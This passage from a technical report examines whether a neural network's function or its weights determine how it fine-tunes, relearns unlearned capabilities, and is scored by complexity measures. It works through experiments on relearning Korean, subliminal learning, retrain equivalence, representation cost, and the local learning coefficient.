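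The students might also have differed on inputs that the distillation text rarely or never contained, such as Korean written in Latin letters or sentences that switch between languages. Such differences could predict relearning but not directly cause it, because the first-order formula for a gradient step on Korean text contains only the kernel and the outputs on that text. If the bilingual student handled mixed sentences better than the oracle, that would be another effect of whatever made its kernel different.

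The experiment doesn't distinguish stored capability from leftover traces in the outputs. The fresh student also matched the oracle only approximately, yet it relearned no faster. Approximate matching alone therefore doesn't produce fast relearning, and the bilingual student's advantage must come from its earlier training. But that training could have left both traces in the outputs and structure in the weights, and it could also have made the model easier to train in general. Fine-tuning the models on a third language would show whether the advantage is specific to Korean.

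The experiment shows that a close match on the relevant text, by the standard measure, is not enough to predict how a model will fine-tune. It does not show that two models with exactly the same function can relearn at different speeds, because nobody established that the students agreed on every input. The function might still determine the speed through differences too small to measure, as in the earlier example of two tanh networks with nearly equal outputs and very different kernels.

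### Keeping part of the old weights

Lee and colleagues also varied how much of the old weights a student kept. They first suppressed the bilingual model's Korean by training it towards uniform predictions on Korean text. Its Korean loss rose from 3.47 to 12.38, while its English loss barely changed, from 4.94 to 4.99. They then damaged a copy of the suppressed model by setting its weights to

(1 − α)θ + αβN

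where θ stands for the suppressed model's weights and N for random noise. With α = 0 the weights stay as they are, and with α = β = 1 they become entirely random. Finally, they distilled the suppressed model into the damaged copy until the copy regained at least 95% of its teacher's performance on English, or until it had gone through the training data once.

The more they damaged the weights, the more slowly the copy relearned Korean. The relationship was roughly linear for language, but in arithmetic, relearning slowed meaningfully only from about α = 0.55. This graded effect is better evidence that the old weights matter than a comparison of two students is. But the copies' behaviour was also matched less closely. Two copies with 95% of the teacher's English performance can still differ in their outputs on Korean, and greater damage may have removed traces from those outputs as well as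 structure from the weights.

Changing β, which scales the noise, had much less effect than changing α, and shrinking the weights without adding any noise could also work. In a ReLU network without biases, shrinking every weight by the same factor only multiplies the output by a constant, which leaves the function's shape unchanged. Transformers are more complicated, but the result suggests that part of the change may happen during the distillation that follows, when the optimizer starts from much smaller weights.

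### The same outputs can teach two students different things

A student's weights affect what it learns from a teacher's outputs. Lee's essay cites research on subliminal learning, in which a teacher passes a behavioural trait to a student through seemingly unrelated data, but only if both started from the same weights. *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025) proves a theorem about a single step of this process.

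The teacher starts at weights θ₀ and takes one small gradient step of size ε on some loss L:

Δ_T = −ε∇L(θ₀)

The student also starts at θ₀. It takes one small step of size η towards the teacher's new outputs on a set of inputs that may have nothing to do with L. Let J be the parameter Jacobian on those inputs. The teacher's outputs there have changed by about JΔ_T, so with squared error the student's step is

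Δ_S ≈ ηJᵀJΔ_T

The inner product of the two steps is then about η‖JΔ_T‖², which can't be negative. Since Δ_T points in the direction that lowers L, the student's step also lowers L, by about (η/ε)‖JΔ_T‖², unless the teacher's step had no first-order effect on the outputs that the student copies.

The theorem requires the same architecture, the same starting weights and small gradient steps. Starting with the same function is not enough. For example, the network f(x) = v(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂) computes zero on every input when v = 0, whatever the values of w₁ and w₂. A teacher that starts this way trains on the input (1, 0) with target 1, and two students then train to match its new output at (0, 1). All three use squared error and a step size of 0.1.

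| | Teacher | Student with the same weights | Student with the same function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting weights (w₁, w₂, v) | (1, 1, 0) | (1, 1, 0) | (1, −1, 0) |
| Training input and target | (1, 0), target 1 | (0, 1), target 0.1 | (0, 1), target 0.1 |
| Output at (0, 1) after the step | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Output at (1, 0) after the step | 0.1 | 0.01 | −0.01 |

Both students make the same progress at (0, 1), where they copy the teacher. But at (1, 0), the student with the teacher's starting weights moves towards the teacher's target, while the other moves away from it. The two students gave the same output for every input before training, so nobody could have predicted this difference by comparing their starting outputs.

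This fits another result of Lee and colleagues. They suppressed Korean with three unlearning methods, then distilled each suppressed model into a fresh student. The students relearned Korean substantially more slowly than their teachers. In their account, a fresh student copies the teacher's behaviour without inheriting the structure behind it. The theorem doesn't prove this, because it covers only a single step and, when the starting weights differ, guarantees neither that the trait passes on nor that it doesn't.

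The theorem also makes it harder to distinguish stored capability from traces in the outputs. A teacher's outputs on unrelated inputs can contain information about its training, but only a student with suitable weights learns it. A small difference in outputs might therefore have a large effect on one student and none on another.

### Models with equal loss

Earlier comparisons matched models only in their average loss, which is a weaker condition than agreement on the data. Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, generated artificial text so that they could calculate the true probability of each missing word. On text from a random grammar, the lowest possible loss was 3.196. They trained one Transformer with 235 million weights normally, and another with an extra objective designed to make it worse at later tasks without changing its pre-training loss.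 They also considered a "lookup table", an imaginary model whose internal features are the true probabilities.

The later tasks were to identify hidden grammatical symbols in a sentence. Liu and colleagues kept each model's features fixed and trained a new linear classifier on top of them:

| | Pre-training loss | Accuracy, task A | Accuracy, task B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal training | 3.204 | 89.9% | 49.2% |
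| Adversarial training | 3.206 | 83.1% | 42.3% |
| Lookup table | 3.196 | 71.2% | 39.7% |

The lookup table's outputs are perfect, but its features are the least useful of the three. The new classifier takes the hidden features as input, not the outputs, and those features can differ even between models that compute exactly the same function. The test is therefore only indirect evidence about how a model's own outputs change during fine-tuning.

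The two trained models also weren't as close as their losses suggest. Subtracting 3.196 from each loss gives average divergences from the true probabilities of 0.008 and 0.010. Assuming natural-log units, Pinsker's inequality allows the two models' probabilities for the same outcome to differ by up to 13 percentage points on average. Some of the gap in accuracy might be associated with differences in their functions.

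Liu and colleagues found that the trace of the Hessian, a measure of sharpness computed from the weights, distinguished models that the loss did not. The normally trained model had a trace of 8.01 and scored 55.7% on a third grammar task, while the adversarially trained model had a trace of 19.34 and scored 50.2%. They also proved that SGD, after reaching the minimum loss, drifts towards minima with a smaller trace. The proof assumes that the minima form a smooth surface and that the learning rate is very small, and the experiments used AdamW rather than SGD.

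This work is also the source of the 10% difference that Reizinger and colleagues attributed to fine-tuning a small Transformer embedded in a larger one. The figure seems to come from a different comparison, in which the linear classifier's accuracy rose from 40.4% to 50.5% as Liu and colleagues increased model size at almost constant pre-training loss. They viewed the small models as embedded in a large one only to compare their Hessian traces.

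Reizinger and colleagues showed how much two models with nearly equal loss can differ in their outputs. They trained small Transformers on the language introduced earlier, in which a's are followed by the same number of b's. They then gave the models prompts that never occur in that language and counted how often the completed strings had equal numbers of a's and b's.

| | Validation loss | Completions with equal numbers |
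|---|---|---|
| Normal training | 0.0215 | 43.7% |
| Extra training on misleading completions | 0.0223 | 0% |
| Extra training on correct completions | 0.0199 | 83% |

The 43.7% is an average over 20 runs, which ranged from 34% to 63%. Reizinger and colleagues treat the losses as equal, although the model with the most correct completions had a loss about 7% below the normally trained model's. They didn't fine-tune the models on such strings. If someone did, the model that already completes 83% of them correctly would presumably start well ahead, and its behaviour outside the data, measured on a few test prompts, would be enough to explain its lead.

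### Training in a different order

Unlearning also raises the question of whether a model's training history matters beyond its present outputs. In *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, Yu, He and colleagues (2025) studied retrain equivalence, a common goal of unlearning. A model meets this goal if it makes nearly the same predictions after unlearning as a model trained from scratch without the unwanted data. They considered local methods, which use only gradients computed on the data to be forgotten.

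Their theorem is about linear regression, f(x) = θ·x, with more weights than the data can determine. Two models learn the same two data sets in opposite orders. Each stage of training penalizes moving far from the previous weights, so the order affects the result. Both models then unlearn the same k examples by gradient ascent, which raises the loss on them. If X is the table of inputs to be forgotten, the difference between the two models' weights after t steps is

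Δθ_t = (I + (2η/k)XᵀX)ᵗ Δθ₀

With one input of length 1 and a step size of 0.1, the difference between the two models' outputs on that input grows by 20% per step. A difference of 0.01 becomes 0.38 after 20 steps and 14.7 after 40. Once they are far enough apart, at most one of them can still be close to the retrained model.

The theorem doesn't show that unlearning depends on anything beyond the function. In linear regression, different weights always compute different functions. The only part of Δθ₀ that grows is the part that changes the outputs on the inputs to be forgotten, so if the models agreed on those inputs, the difference between them would never grow. The initial difference between their outputs on those inputs is enough to predict the difference after any number of steps, even if the order of training is unknown.

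Yu and colleagues also tested language models from the Llama and Qwen families, with between 1 and 14 billion weights. They fine-tuned each model on the same four data sets and varied when it saw the one it would later have to forget. For the Llama model with 8 billion weights, gradient ascent lowered the average log-probability of the targeted responses by the following amounts:

| Position of the data set in training | Fall in log-probability |
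|---|---|
| First | 14.9 |
| Second | 7.2 |
| Third | 8.2 |
| Last | 2.9 |

Unlearning was usually slowest when it came straight after learning. Yu and colleagues report one exception among 15 combinations of model and unlearning method, but their table shows two, both for the same method on Qwen models. The order also affected how much unlearning changed accuracy on a test of mathematical reasoning, and in some models this change differed by more than 20 percentage points between orders.

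Most of these models already gave different outputs before unlearning, so their functions could account for much of the variation. For two of the Llama models, however, two training orders led to nearly identical initial predictions on both the forgotten and the retained prompts, and the models still diverged. Yu and colleagues had reset the optimizer at every training stage, so running averages left over from earlier stages don't explain the difference. They conclude that the initial likelihood of a response, which Ren and Sutherland had pointed to, is not enough to predict how unlearning will proceed. This is evidence against one simple measure based on outputs, but the models matched only in the average probability they gave to particular responses, which is much weaker than agreeing on every possible next token.

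In a further experiment, a Llama model with 3 billion weights was trained on two phrasings of the same answer and then made to unlearn one of them. Only the targeted phrasing became less likely with four of the six training orders, but both did with the other two. In the first-order formula, the training order probably changed the tangent kernel between the two phrasings. It remains an open question whether the models' outputs could have revealed this in advance.

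### A test that could separate the explanations

Reizinger and colleagues called for measures of how well a model can be fine-tuned, and asked whether models that fine-tune well resemble each other in their weights or in their functions. A stricter version of Lee and colleagues' experiment could help answer this. Before any fine-tuning, researchers would choose a measure that uses only the models' outputs. They would then check whether it predicts how fast matched models relearn.

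One would start with many models of the same architecture that had seen different amounts of Korean, from none to half of their training text, with several random initializations for each amount. All of them would learn to imitate the same English-only model until their divergence from it fell below a fixed limit on new text. Several simple measures could then be candidates:

- the probability that a model gives to correct Korean tokens, including very unlikely ones;
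- its loss on sentences that mix Korean and English;
- how much its loss falls between the beginning and the end of a long Korean document, since a model with some remaining knowledge of Korean might pick up the language again from context.

Choosing the measure in advance matters because a model has so many outputs that some measure of them could fit by chance. An unrelated measure has a 1 in 120 chance of ranking five models in exactly the right order, so someone who tried 120 such measures, all independent, would have a 63% chance of finding at least one that did. With ten models, the chance for a single measure falls to 1 in 3.6 million. The measure should also be simple, to rule out the earlier trick of recovering the weights from the outputs and fine-tuning a copy.

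The output measure could be compared with the tangent kernel computed on a small sample of Korean text. If the output measure predicted relearning as well as the kernel did, knowing the weights would add little in practice, at least for models trained this way. If only the kernel predicted relearning, Lee's account of stored capability would be more plausible, although a better output measure might still predict it.

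For some models, the test should also include a copy with rescaled attention heads, like those in Kim's experiments. Any difference in relearning speed between a model and its rescaled copy would show how much variation cannot be detected by measuring outputs.

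## What can a complexity measure defined on functions still tell us?

A function-space complexity measure scores a network by its outputs alone, so it gives rescaled copies of a network the same score. This limits what the score can predict about a network's later behaviour, but not about which function a network will learn.

### Three scores

Lempel–Ziv complexity suits networks that answer 0 or 1. Write the answers to all N possible inputs in a row, s, and cut the row into words, each of which is the shortest stretch that hasn't occurred earlier in the row. (The earlier occurrence may overlap the word, and a repeated stretch at the very end still counts as a word.) If W(s) is the number of words and s′ is the same row in reverse, a common version of the score is

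log₂(N) · [W(s) + W(s′)] / 2

A row of N identical answers scores log₂(N). Three input bits give a row of eight answers, so a network that always answers 0 scores 3. A network that copies its last input bit gives the row 01010101, which splits into three pieces (0, 1 and 010101) and scores 9. A network that answers 1 only when the number of 1s in its input is odd gives 01101001, which splits into five pieces (0, 1, 10, 100 and 1) and scores 15.

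Geometric complexity is the mean squared size of the input gradient over n data points:

(1/n) Σᵢ ‖∇ₓf(xᵢ)‖²

It is closely related to the input gradients that Ma and Ying bounded at flat minima.

The remaining measure is for functions of one input. It is the integral of |f″(x)| over all x, which adds up how much the slope changes. In a ReLU network the slope changes only at kinks, so the integral is the sum of the sizes of those changes. For the four networks from the start of the report, the two gradient-based scores are as follows:

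| Network | Function | Mean squared slope at x = −1 and x = 2 | Total change in slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | ReLU(x) + ReLU(x) | 2 | 2 |
| B | 2 ReLU(x) + ReLU(x − 1) | 4.5 | 3 |
| C | 2 ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) | 2.5 | 3 |
| D | ½ ReLU(2x) + ReLU(x) | 2 | 2 |

A and D compute the same function, so they get equal scores although their tangent kernels differ.

### How much a score can explain

Giving equivalent networks equal scores matters only to the extent that their responses vary. In a given collection of networks, the variance of the response splits exactly into two parts:

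total variance = variance between functions + average variance within fibres

The variance between functions compares the average response for each function. A score can explain this part at most.

For example, consider four single units v·ReLU(wx), one for each combination of an output z of 1 or 2 at x = 1 and a conserved quantity d = w² − v² of 0 or 3. The response is the kernel √(d² + 4z²), which sets the speed of learning. It is 2 and 3.61 for the units with z = 1, and 4 and 5 for those with z = 2. The total variance is 1.17, of which 0.72 comes from the difference between the two functions and 0.45 from differences between units that compute the same function. A complexity measure defined on functions gives those units the same value, so it can explain at most 62% of the variance. If all four units had d = 0, it could explain all of it.

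### Which claims about simplicity survive

Researchers who study simplicity bias try to explain why networks with far more weights than examples tend to learn simple functions. Reizinger and colleagues list several findings. Valle-Pérez and others found that networks with random weights tend to compute Boolean functions with low Lempel–Ziv complexity, and Mingard and others found a bias towards low-entropy functions, whose outputs are mostly 0 or mostly 1. Other researchers reported biases towards functions that change little when one input bit flips and towards low-frequency functions. Networks also seem to learn roughly linear functions first and more complex ones later.

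All of these claims are about which function a network computes, so the fact that different weights can compute the same function doesn't undermine them. It doesn't undermine explanations of test error either, because networks that compute the same function have the same test error.

A network with a simple function will not necessarily be easy to fine-tune or hard to damage. The units (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) both have a total change in slope of 1, but they responded very differently to the same training step and the same noise.

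A complexity measure defined on functions can only partly tell us what a network will learn next. *Implicit Bias in Wide Neural Networks* (Montúfar, 2021) describes wide ReLU networks with one input, x, trained by gradient descent on squared error. Training ends at a function that fits the data and whose difference from the starting function has a small second derivative, where curvature is penalized more at some values of x than at others. This measure is defined on functions, but the distribution of the starting weights determines how strong the penalty is at each x. Two networks with the same starting function can therefore learn different functions from the same data if their weights came from different distributions.

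### Scoring the function on more inputs

An obvious fix is to compute the score on a larger domain. On positive inputs, networks A and C both compute the same straight line with slope 2, so any score computed there is the same for both. Over all real inputs, A's total change in slope is 2 and C's is 3. For language models, the added inputs could be unusual prompts.

The repair does nothing for A and D, and it can introduce differences that don't matter. Consider

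ReLU(x) + ReLU(x − 10) and ReLU(x) + 5 ReLU(x − 10)

The total change in slope is 2 for one network and 6 for the other. But if both train on inputs below 10, the second unit stays inactive on the training data and receives no gradient, so under plain gradient descent the outputs of both networks change by the same amount everywhere. A larger domain helps only if the added inputs are relevant to the new task, and a score doesn't indicate which ones are.

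Lempel–Ziv complexity is also impractical for functions with many input bits, because each added bit doubles the length of the row of answers. Seven bits give 128 answers, and 30 bits give more than a billion.

### The cheapest weights for a function

Another fix scores a function by its representation cost, the smallest value of a weight-based cost over all weight settings that compute that function. The minimum is needed because, as Rosasco points out in *Infinite Width Neural Networks & RKBS*, the size of a network's weights does not define a norm on its function, although it does for a linear model.

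Savarese, Evron and colleagues (2019), in *How do infinite width bounded norm networks look in function space?*, worked this out for ReLU networks with one input and one hidden layer of any width. Their cost is half the sum of the squared weights, leaving out biases:

C(θ) = ½ Σᵢ (vᵢ² + wᵢ²)

As with weight decay, a single unit costs least when its two weights have equal size. Its cost is then |vw|, which is the change in slope at its kink. Adding up the units suggests that the representation cost is the integral of |f″|. This is almost right. The full result is

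R(f) = max( ∫|f″(x)| dx, |f′(−∞) + f′(∞)| )

where f′(−∞) and f′(∞) are the slopes at the far left and far right. The second term matters for functions such as f(x) = x, which has no curvature but still needs hidden units. One can write it as ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), which costs 2, and the slopes at the two ends also add up to 2.

For f(x) = ReLU(x), the slope rises from 0 to 1, so the integral is 1. The slopes at the ends also add up to 1, so R(f) = 1. Half the sum of the squared weights is also 1 for the balanced unit (1, 1), but for the unbalanced unit (10, 0.1) it is ½(100 + 0.01), or about 50. R(f) therefore matches the first unit's value but is too small by a factor of about 50 for the second.

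The formula is harder to state for functions with several inputs. In *A Function Space View of Bounded Norm Infinite Width ReLU Nets*, Ongie, Soudry and Srebro (2019) express the smallest weight norm needed to represent a function using the Radon transform, which integrates the function over every flat slice of the input space. They show that this norm is finite for sufficiently smooth functions.

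Representation cost, R(f), is a good guide to which function a network learns under explicit regularization. Savarese and colleagues proved that penalizing C(θ) while fitting data is equivalent to penalizing R(f), provided that the network has enough units and training finds a global minimum. They also trained networks with 20 and 100 hidden units on the same ten points with a very small penalty. Both networks reached the lowest possible cost, 4.35, so in this experiment R(f) equaled the cost of the trained weights.

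However, the two networks had learned different functions. A slope can rise from 0 to 2 at one kink or by 1 at each of two kinks, and both functions have the same complexity, so more than one function can have the lowest complexity.

Nor does the lowest cost single out one response. An earlier example used two networks that compute the same function:

ReLU(x) + ReLU(1 − x) = ReLU(−x) + ReLU(x − 1) + 1

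Every unit here has weights of size 1, and the output bias is not penalised, so both networks have a penalty of 2. The slope of the function changes by 1 at x = 0 and by 1 at x = 1, and the slopes at the two ends sum to zero, so 2 is also the minimum penalty for this function. Yet the two networks responded differently to the same gradient step. Weight decay pulls a network towards the minimum penalty, but here knowing that a network had reached it would not be enough to predict its response.

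### Flatness in place of size

One can also minimize sharpness instead of the size of the weights. SGD can settle only at minima that are flat enough for its step size. *The Implicit Bias of Minima Stability* (Mulayoff, Michaeli and Soudry, 2021) shows that for ReLU networks with one input, the learned function f at such a minimum has a bounded integral of |f″| times a weighting function, and the bound gets tighter as the step size grows. The weighting function is larger near the centre of the training data than near the edges, so f tends to be smoothest in the centre.

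A simplified calculation shows where the weight comes from. It uses the trace of the Hessian, which for a network that fits its n examples perfectly is the average of K(xᵢ,xᵢ). A unit with a kink at t contributes

(1/n) Σ [w²(xᵢ − t)² + v²(1 + xᵢ²)] = w²P + v²Q

where the sum runs over the examples on which the unit is active, and P and Q stand for the averages that multiply w² and v². For a fixed change in slope |vw|, the smallest possible value is 2|vw|√(PQ). Each kink therefore adds at least its change in slope times a factor that depends on the data.

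Suppose the training inputs are −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2. A kink at 0 has a factor of 2.37, while a kink at 1.5 has a factor of only 0.45, because a unit that faces right is active on a single example. The same is true at −1.5 for a unit that faces left. Sharp bends near the edges of the data therefore add little to the complexity measure.

*The Implicit Bias of Minima Stability in Multivariate Shallow ReLU Networks* (2023) extends the theory to networks with several inputs and gives an example of a function that fails the stability condition at every positive step size. Information about training can therefore rule out some functions. We can infer less about a minimum from its function, because rescaling the weights can make the minimum sharper without changing the function.

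Minimizing size and minimizing sharpness also lead to different weights in the same fibre. The sum of squares, which measures size, is smallest when w and v are equal. For the kink at 1.5, the trace, which measures sharpness, is smallest when w is about 4.5 times v. So before using a minimum as a stand-in for a real network, we need to know which quantity, if any, training has minimized.

### Measuring the actual weights

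If the minimum can miss the network at hand, one can add a measure of the weights that it actually has. A kernel complexity does this with the tangent kernel. Let r list the network's errors on the new task and let K be the table of kernel values on the same examples. Then

rᵀK⁻¹r

is the squared length of the smallest weight change that would remove the errors, to first order. For one example with an error of 1, it is 0.5 for the balanced unit and 0.01 for the unbalanced one. This correctly indicates that the unbalanced unit has less far to move.

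The local learning coefficient measures something else. Take a setting of the weights with the lowest possible loss, and consider the volume of nearby settings whose loss is within ε of it. As ε shrinks, this volume shrinks roughly like

V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ

sometimes with an extra power of log(1/ε). The exponent λ is the local learning coefficient. If the loss rises like the sum of d squared weights, the nearby settings form a ball of radius √ε, whose volume is proportional to ε^(d/2), so λ = d/2. For this reason Troiani and Murfet (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals*, describe λ as an effective parameter count, equal to half the number of parameters in the regular case. When some changes to the weights hardly affect the loss, λ is smaller.

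Two weight settings that compute the same function can have different coefficients. For example, suppose the network is BAx, where A and B are 2 × 2 matrices, and the target is zero, so the loss is ‖BA‖². Any setting with B = 0 computes the zero function, whatever A is.

Suppose A stretches one direction by s₁ and the perpendicular direction by s₂, with s₁ the larger. The loss is below ε only if the part of B that acts on the first direction is smaller than about √ε/s₁ and the part that acts on the second is smaller than about √ε/s₂. Each part has two entries, so the areas they can occupy are proportional to ε/s₁² and ε/s₂². Near an invertible A, s₁ and s₂ stay away from zero, so the volume is proportional to ε · ε = ε², and λ = 2.

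A fraction of about √ε of the matrices near A = 0 have s₂ below √ε. For these, the loss stays small as long as the first part of B is small, and the second part can be anything. Weighting by how often each s₁ occurs gives a volume of about ε · √ε, so λ = 3/2. Aoyagi and Watanabe's 2005 general formula for products of two matrices gives the same value.

The setting with A = B = 0 is also the one that gradient descent can't leave, as in LoRA when both matrices start at zero. The coefficient does distinguish it from a trainable setting with an invertible A. But the match with the response is loose:

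| Weights, with B = 0 | λ | First change in BA |
|---|---|---|
| A = 0 | 3/2 | none |
| A of rank one | 3/2 | only along one input direction |
| A = identity | 2 | every direction |
| A = 10 × identity | 2 | every direction, 100 times as far |

The local learning coefficient λ is the same for rescaled copies, while a kernel measure differs between them. For the units (1, 1) and (10, 0.1), with target 1 at x = 1, the nearly optimal weights form a thin strip whose width is proportional to √ε. The strip is about seven times narrower around (10, 0.1), but this changes only the constant c, and λ is ½ for both.

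λ also depends on the loss, and a pretrained network is at a minimum of the old loss, not the new one. A low value means that many nearby settings do the old task about equally well. It does not say whether any of them is good at the new task.

### Can learning prefer one program to another?

The local learning coefficient was developed for Bayesian learning, which uses data to update a prior distribution over weights into a posterior. After n examples, the posterior mass near a perfect solution is proportional to n^(−λ), ignoring factors that vary more slowly with n. In the matrix example, after a million observations, the neighbourhood of A = B = 0 has about 1,000 times as much posterior mass as that of an invertible A, ignoring constants.

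Murfet and Troiani (2025), in *Programs as Singularities*, use this to argue against a purely functional view of inference. In place of neural networks, they study Turing machines, which are simple abstract computers that follow a table of rules. A universal machine reads the table and carries out the rules, and they let it misread each entry with some probability. The programs then become part of a continuous space, in which a program that always gives the right answers is a minimum of the loss.

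How the loss behaves near the minimum depends on how errors spread through the program. For an input x, let gᵢ(x) count the points in the run at which a single misreading of entry i makes the answer wrong. Murfet and Troiani replace the loss with a polynomial H that has the same coefficient λ, and show that

½ ∂²H/∂wᵢ∂wⱼ = average of gᵢ(x)gⱼ(x) over the inputs

If a program uses separate rules for two groups of inputs, one of the factors is always zero for entries from different groups, so the program's structure appears as a pattern of zeros in the second derivatives.

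The loss is flatter around programs that tolerate errors. Suppose a program still gives the right answers after any C misreadings of entries in a set with d dimensions. If only those entries can vary, the coefficient is at most d/(2(C + 1)), compared with a general limit of d/2.

One of the paper's examples is a machine that accepts any string containing the letter A. The machine runs for two steps on the six strings of one or two letters. Its table has 30 possible single changes, and 24 of them never cause a wrong answer on their own. Two combinations of the other six also have no effect to second order, so the loss curves in only four of the 30 directions.

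Two programs that always give the right answers fit any data equally well, so the posterior increasingly favours the one with the smaller λ as the data grows. Murfet and Troiani conclude that inference can favour some algorithms over others that compute the same function, a position they call structural Bayesianism.

The evidence for different geometries is weaker than this conclusion suggests. The paper directly compares two equivalent machines for only one entry of the table, and there the geometry is the same, with a coefficient of ½ for each. The limit for error-correcting programs applies only when the other entries are held fixed. The matrix example does show that two settings with the same function can have different coefficients, but for a much simpler kind of program.

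The geometry also depends on how the universal machine runs the program. A machine that recognizes part of a program and looks up the answer would hide that part's structure. Murfet and Troiani accept this and don't claim that their construction is the only natural one. There is less freedom with neural networks, because the architecture fixes how the outputs depend on the weights, but someone still has to choose the prior.

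Their later paper connects λ to description length. The Solomonoff distribution M gives a string of data a probability by adding up 2^(−length) over all the programs whose output begins with it. Under suitable conditions, for n independent observations,

−log M(data) ≤ nLₙ + λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + O(1)

where Lₙ is the best setting's average loss on the data and m is a whole number that reflects the power of the logarithm in V(ε). The proof builds a single program that chooses weights at random, confines them to smaller and smaller boxes as it goes on, and generates each observation from the centre of the current box. The probability it gives to any data set is within a factor of about 5.2 of the Bayesian model's.

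This lets us interpret simplicity, as measured by λ, in terms of code length, but only as an upper limit. The λ in the formula is the smallest coefficient among all the best settings. In the matrix example it is 3/2, even if the actual network has an invertible A and a coefficient of 2. Because of this minimum, λ depends only on the function and, like representation cost, is the same for all networks that compute that function, even if their weights differ.

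### The case for priors over functions

Valle-Pérez, Mingard, Louis and others treat a random network as a random function. The prior P(f) is the probability that randomly drawn weights compute f, so it is the total probability of the weights in f's fibre. Reizinger and colleagues explain that researchers study this prior because SGD seems to approximate Bayesian inference with it well enough.

A single unit with one input bit is enough to show the idea. It answers 1 if wx + b is positive and 0 otherwise, with w and b drawn from the same normal distribution:

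| Answers at x = 0 and x = 1 | P(f) |
|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 3/8 |
| 1, 1 | 3/8 |
| 0, 1 | 1/8 |
| 1, 0 | 1/8 |

Each constant function is three times as likely as each of the others, although nobody built in a preference for them. If the data give an output of 0 at x = 0, two functions remain, and the unit outputs 0 at x = 1 with probability 3/4. The calculation requires only the volume of each fibre, not where the weights lie within it.

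The best argument for this view is that the same is true of all Bayesian prediction. The probability of an answer is a sum over functions, each counted in proportion to its posterior probability. New data change those probabilities, but the sum still doesn't involve the network's weights. Data can't change the relative probability of two weight settings that compute exactly the same function, because both fit any data equally well. The factor of 1,000 in the matrix example arises only because the example compares neighbourhoods, which include settings that compute other functions close to zero. In terms of functions, the factor only means that many settings near A = B = 0 compute such functions.

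The structural side can answer that developers fine-tune a single network with particular weights, usually by a gradient method, rather than a posterior. Summing over the fibre discards which weights the network has, and those determine how it will respond. For example, when B = 0, a network with A = 0 never starts to learn, while one with an invertible A does. Both compute the same f, so a prior over functions can't distinguish them.

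But networks in practice come from a common recipe, so a complexity measure defined on functions could predict the average response of the networks that the recipe produces for a given function, rather than the response of every member of a fibre. This works if their responses vary little. Very wide linear networks that start from the same distribution and have the same function respond to fine-tuning in nearly the same way, so the average is an accurate prediction. For networks of ordinary width, the variance within fibres limits how accurate the prediction can be. That variance was 38% of the total in the example with four units, but those units were chosen by hand. Estimating it for language models would require many networks from one recipe that match closely in function, and the same fine-tuning run for each.
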